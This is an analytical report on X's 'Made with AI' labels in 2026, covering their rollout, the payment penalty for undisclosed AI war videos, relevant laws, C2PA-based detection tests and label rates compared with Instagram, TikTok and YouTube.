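A few months before its AI labels, X introduced an impact-based label. PiunikaWeb's *X launches manipulated media labels* (2025) described a "Manipulated media" notice that linked to the Authenticity rule. Musk promoted the notice in late January 2026, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026). The notice was for doctored media intended to mislead, so a harmless AI portrait would not get one.

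On 22 February 2026 the app researcher Nima Owji found an unreleased switch for marking a post "Made with AI". BuzzInContent's *X introduces Made with AI label for creator posts* (2026) reported that it covered text, images and video. Techweez's *X rolls out Made with AI label* (2026) reported the launch on 2 March. A day later Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) still called the switch a test, so X was probably releasing it gradually. X had described this feature to Senator Warner in 2024.

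Owji expected that leaving the switch off for AI content would break X's rules, but that didn't happen. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared X with Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and found in August 2026 that only X had no general rule requiring creators to disclose AI media. The other three required disclosure for realistic content, although Instagram's rule excluded images.

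Automatic labels followed within about three weeks. By 24 March, users were reporting "Made with AI" on posts they had not marked, according to Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts*. Users can remove a label they added, but Roboin found the setting greyed out on a post that X had labelled.

X also has a "Made with Grok Imagine" label for media from its own generator. As of August, both labels were visible directly on the post, but readers couldn't click either one to find out why it was there. "Made with AI" looked the same whether the author or X had added it, whereas TikTok and Instagram show who applied the label.

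X has been working on that gap. On 10 November 2026 Michael O'Herlihy, its head of brand safety, presented labels that would show how AI was used in a post and why X had flagged it. X had been labelling some uploads automatically since March, so the new part was the explanation, although Hutchinson described this as a test of automated detection. The explanation would give creators something specific to dispute, and X could use their replies to train its system.

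### Lost payments for undisclosed war videos

X's only known penalty for failing to disclose AI media is financial. On 3 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, head of product Nikita Bier announced that creators who posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without disclosure would be suspended from X's revenue-sharing programme for 90 days, and permanently after a second violation. The videos could stay up, as 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026) pointed out.

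Engadget called this X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI content. The rule is very narrow because it carries no penalty for unpaid accounts, and Bier's wording covers videos but not still images.

X said it would find violations through Community Notes or through "meta data (or other signals)" from AI tools. In *X and Trump admin decide fact-checking is good, actually*, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) found 11 posts with AI-made media about the war that had a visible note. These posts had over 36 million views. Another 38 proposed notes on such posts lacked enough ratings to appear, and those posts had 47 million views. If X acted only on visible notes, more than half of the views in this sample would have gone to posts that escaped the penalty, though X might catch some of those posts through metadata.

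In mid-March, Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, said the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI-made war content. One paid-tier account had ignored Bier's personal request to label an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames, and the post passed two million views. Both details come from an AFP report published by Channels TV, *AI Fakes About Iran-US War Swirl On X Despite Policy Crackdown* (2026). X did not answer when AFP asked how many accounts had lost payments, so nobody outside the company can say how often it applied the penalty.

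*Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations* (Puri, 2026) reports that Meta will limit recommendations of undisclosed realistic AI images, video and audio on Instagram and Facebook. This penalty is broader because it affects an account's reach whether or not the account earns money from posts.

### Did the law force the change?

X added its labels as several governments were introducing labelling rules. India's amended IT Rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026, require large social networks to ask uploaders whether their content is AI-made, check the answers by technical means and label AI-made content. Owji found X's switch two days after those rules took effect. Vietnam's law requiring clear labels on photorealistic AI content took effect on 1 March.

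In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users there to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. One option, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to put "prominent markings" on realistic fakes that could pass as authentic and give users an easy way to mark such content themselves. The "Made with AI" switch looks much like the second part of that measure, but the article does not directly require platforms to label anything.

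Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, with four extra months for systems already on the market. Makers of AI generators must put machine-readable marks in their output, and people who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they did, unless they act in a purely personal capacity. A social network does not take on either duty by hosting this content. The law could still help X indirectly, since more uploaded files should carry marks that X can read.

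X has not said that any of these laws caused the change. PiunikaWeb reported that Bier said the label was added because people open X to find out what real users think. He said the payment rule was needed to protect access to authentic information in wartime. The dates make legal pressure plausible, especially from India, but this is an inference. X's 2024 promise to Warner shows that it planned the switch well before the Indian and Vietnamese rules took effect.

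### How X recognises AI-made media

X does not name a detection method for the labels on its policy pages. Bier's remark about metadata comes closest to an official description, but it concerned payments.

When X detects an AI-made image, it shows the author a brief message. Roboin found that the message's internal name includes "C2PA", which was the best early clue to how X detects these images. Roboin then uploaded one image each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and X labelled only the ChatGPT image. According to Roboin, Grok did not support C2PA at the time, which could explain why X did not label its image, but Gemini did. Other users reported that X had labelled their Gemini images, and some said it had labelled pictures made without AI. Roboin concluded that X probably used C2PA data as one factor among several.

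Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a larger test on 21 September 2026. They asked ten AI tools for hyperrealistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street and got 17 files, since some tools made only one kind. They checked each file for provenance data and watermarks, posted the files publicly from an empty account, and looked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

X labelled 7 of the 17 files, or 41%. Its decisions split cleanly by tool:

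| AI tool | Valid C2PA data in the files | Files X labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Runway | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Adobe | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| CapCut | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| Meta AI | No, other metadata only | 0 of 1 |
| HappyHorse | No, other metadata and a visible watermark | 0 of 1 |
| Kling AI | No, other metadata and a visible watermark | 0 of 2 |
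| Luma | No, visible watermark only | 0 of 2 |

Every file that X labelled had valid C2PA data, and X labelled none of the six files without it. The data may well be necessary for an automatic label, but it is not enough, because X did not label four files from Adobe and CapCut that also had it. Google's hidden watermark, SynthID, can't be the deciding signal either, because X labelled the two Grok files and OpenAI's video, which lacked it.

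X may read Content Credentials but act only on those from certain generators, which would fit these results. It might have left out Adobe because Photoshop attaches the same kind of record to ordinary edited photographs, which caused Meta's trouble with photographers. This is speculation, and it would not explain why the CapCut files went unlabeled. X could have labeled both the Adobe and CapCut files, since free public tools could read their records.

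### X against the other platforms

| Platform | Files labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube (videos only) | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |

X came last, and it also trailed on videos alone, labelling three of the eight files compared with YouTube's five. However, Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. Six of Instagram's 14 labels seem to have been only in the description, which would leave eight that a person scrolling past could see, compared with X's seven.

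X also labelled files that its rivals missed. TikTok labelled none of the OpenAI or Runway files, although they had valid C2PA data and TikTok sits on C2PA's steering committee. YouTube missed the OpenAI and Grok videos.

The 41% is a rough figure. X treated the image and the video from each tool alike, so the 17 files amount to about ten separate tests, all from one account on one day. The percentage also depends heavily on which tools the researchers picked. If most AI media on X comes from Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, X may label much more than 41% of untouched files.

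However, many files are changed before they are uploaded. Mantzarlis (October 2025) found in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI-made video to a laptop or cropping it was enough to lose the metadata that many platforms rely on, so even an honest user may avoid a label by accident.

When someone saves a labelled picture from X and posts it on another network, the file may contain no AI label or provenance signal that the other network can read. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the files they had uploaded and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original provenance signals, apart from those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could read. They could test only images on X. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file.

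### How many posts have a label

Upload tests don't show what people see in their feeds, so Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts in late August 2026 by searching for 20 keywords. Fifteen keywords concerned subjects where fakes could harm the public, such as war, migrants, Trump and storms. The other five, such as "deepfake", were about AI itself.

| Platform | All sampled posts with an AI label | Risk-related keywords | AI keywords |
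|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 34% | 19% | 74% |
| TikTok | 21% | 11% | 50% |
| YouTube | 12% | 5% | 33% |
| X | 5% | 1% | 18% |

Labels appeared on 1% of the 1,926 X posts, or roughly 20. The figures include both labels added by creators and automatic ones, and nobody outside the company can tell the two apart on X.

Nobody knows how much of the sampled media was AI-made, so a low share doesn't prove that X misses more AI media. X may have less of it under these keywords. The sample also included still images on X but only short videos on Instagram and YouTube. The age of the posts doesn't explain the gap, because newer posts were more likely to have a label across all the platforms combined, and X's sample was the newest, with 92% of its posts from July 2026 or later.

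To better estimate the true rate, the researchers examined 500 of the posts by hand, 125 from each platform. Among posts found with risk-related keywords, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. The rates for AI-made media and deepfakes in this group ranged from 20% to 50% across the four platforms, but each platform's rate is based on too few posts for a meaningful ranking. The researchers also counted only clear cases, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

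They checked the deepfakes again two to four weeks later. X had deleted none of the ones found on its platform, though four, all sexual, had an age restriction. TikTok had deleted three and Instagram one.

X could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its own label counts. It files moderation decisions in the EU's public DSA database and tags some as "synthetic media", but no one can tell from the entries how many labels it applied.

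### The case against relying on labels

One objection to AI labels is that platforms apply them to the wrong things, as Meta did with photographers' pictures in 2024. Meta's label at the time read "Made with AI", according to its account in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. X adopted that wording after Meta had dropped it, and gave authors no way to remove an automatic label.

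Meta still has this problem despite having more experience. In September 2026, Instagram was putting AI labels on photographs that people had edited with Canva's background remover, while missing pictures that AI had made, according to *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) from the news aggregator gen-ai.news.

No one knows how often X mislabels ordinary photographs. Roboin's evidence consists of user complaints, and Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded only AI-made files, so their test could not produce a false positive. YouTube has a sensible compromise that lets creators remove a label that comes from its internal detection system, but not one based on more reliable signals.

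Missing labels may do more damage than wrong ones. Some of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labeling some AI media can make people more likely to believe misleading AI media that has no label, presumably because they take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. This is a serious concern on X because a careless user who posts straight from ChatGPT gets a label, while someone who first removes the metadata doesn't. The fakes that gain credibility are therefore likely to include the most deliberate ones.

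Other studies in the same review found that labels help people recognise AI-made content and can help counter misinformation, and that users generally want them. But labelled posts can get less engagement, so honest creators have a reason to leave a voluntary label off.

Signed provenance records also raise a privacy problem because they can reveal the camera, editing software or prompt behind a picture. Even the camera model could help someone identify a person who photographed police at a protest. This is a good reason to strip the record from the public copy of a file, but a weak argument against labels, because X can read the record on upload, show a label and then discard the details. It appears to do roughly this with images from some generators.

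X has made little use of these arguments. Its Authenticity rule has an exception for uncertain cases, which reflects a worry about mistakes, but the exception concerns deceptive media rather than AI labels. O'Herlihy's plan to let creators dispute a label does allow for errors. Bier has raised a different problem, that much AI-written text on X comes from real people who use chatbots to express themselves, so removing bots would not remove it. X has no known public position on the credibility of unlabelled fakes or the privacy of provenance data.
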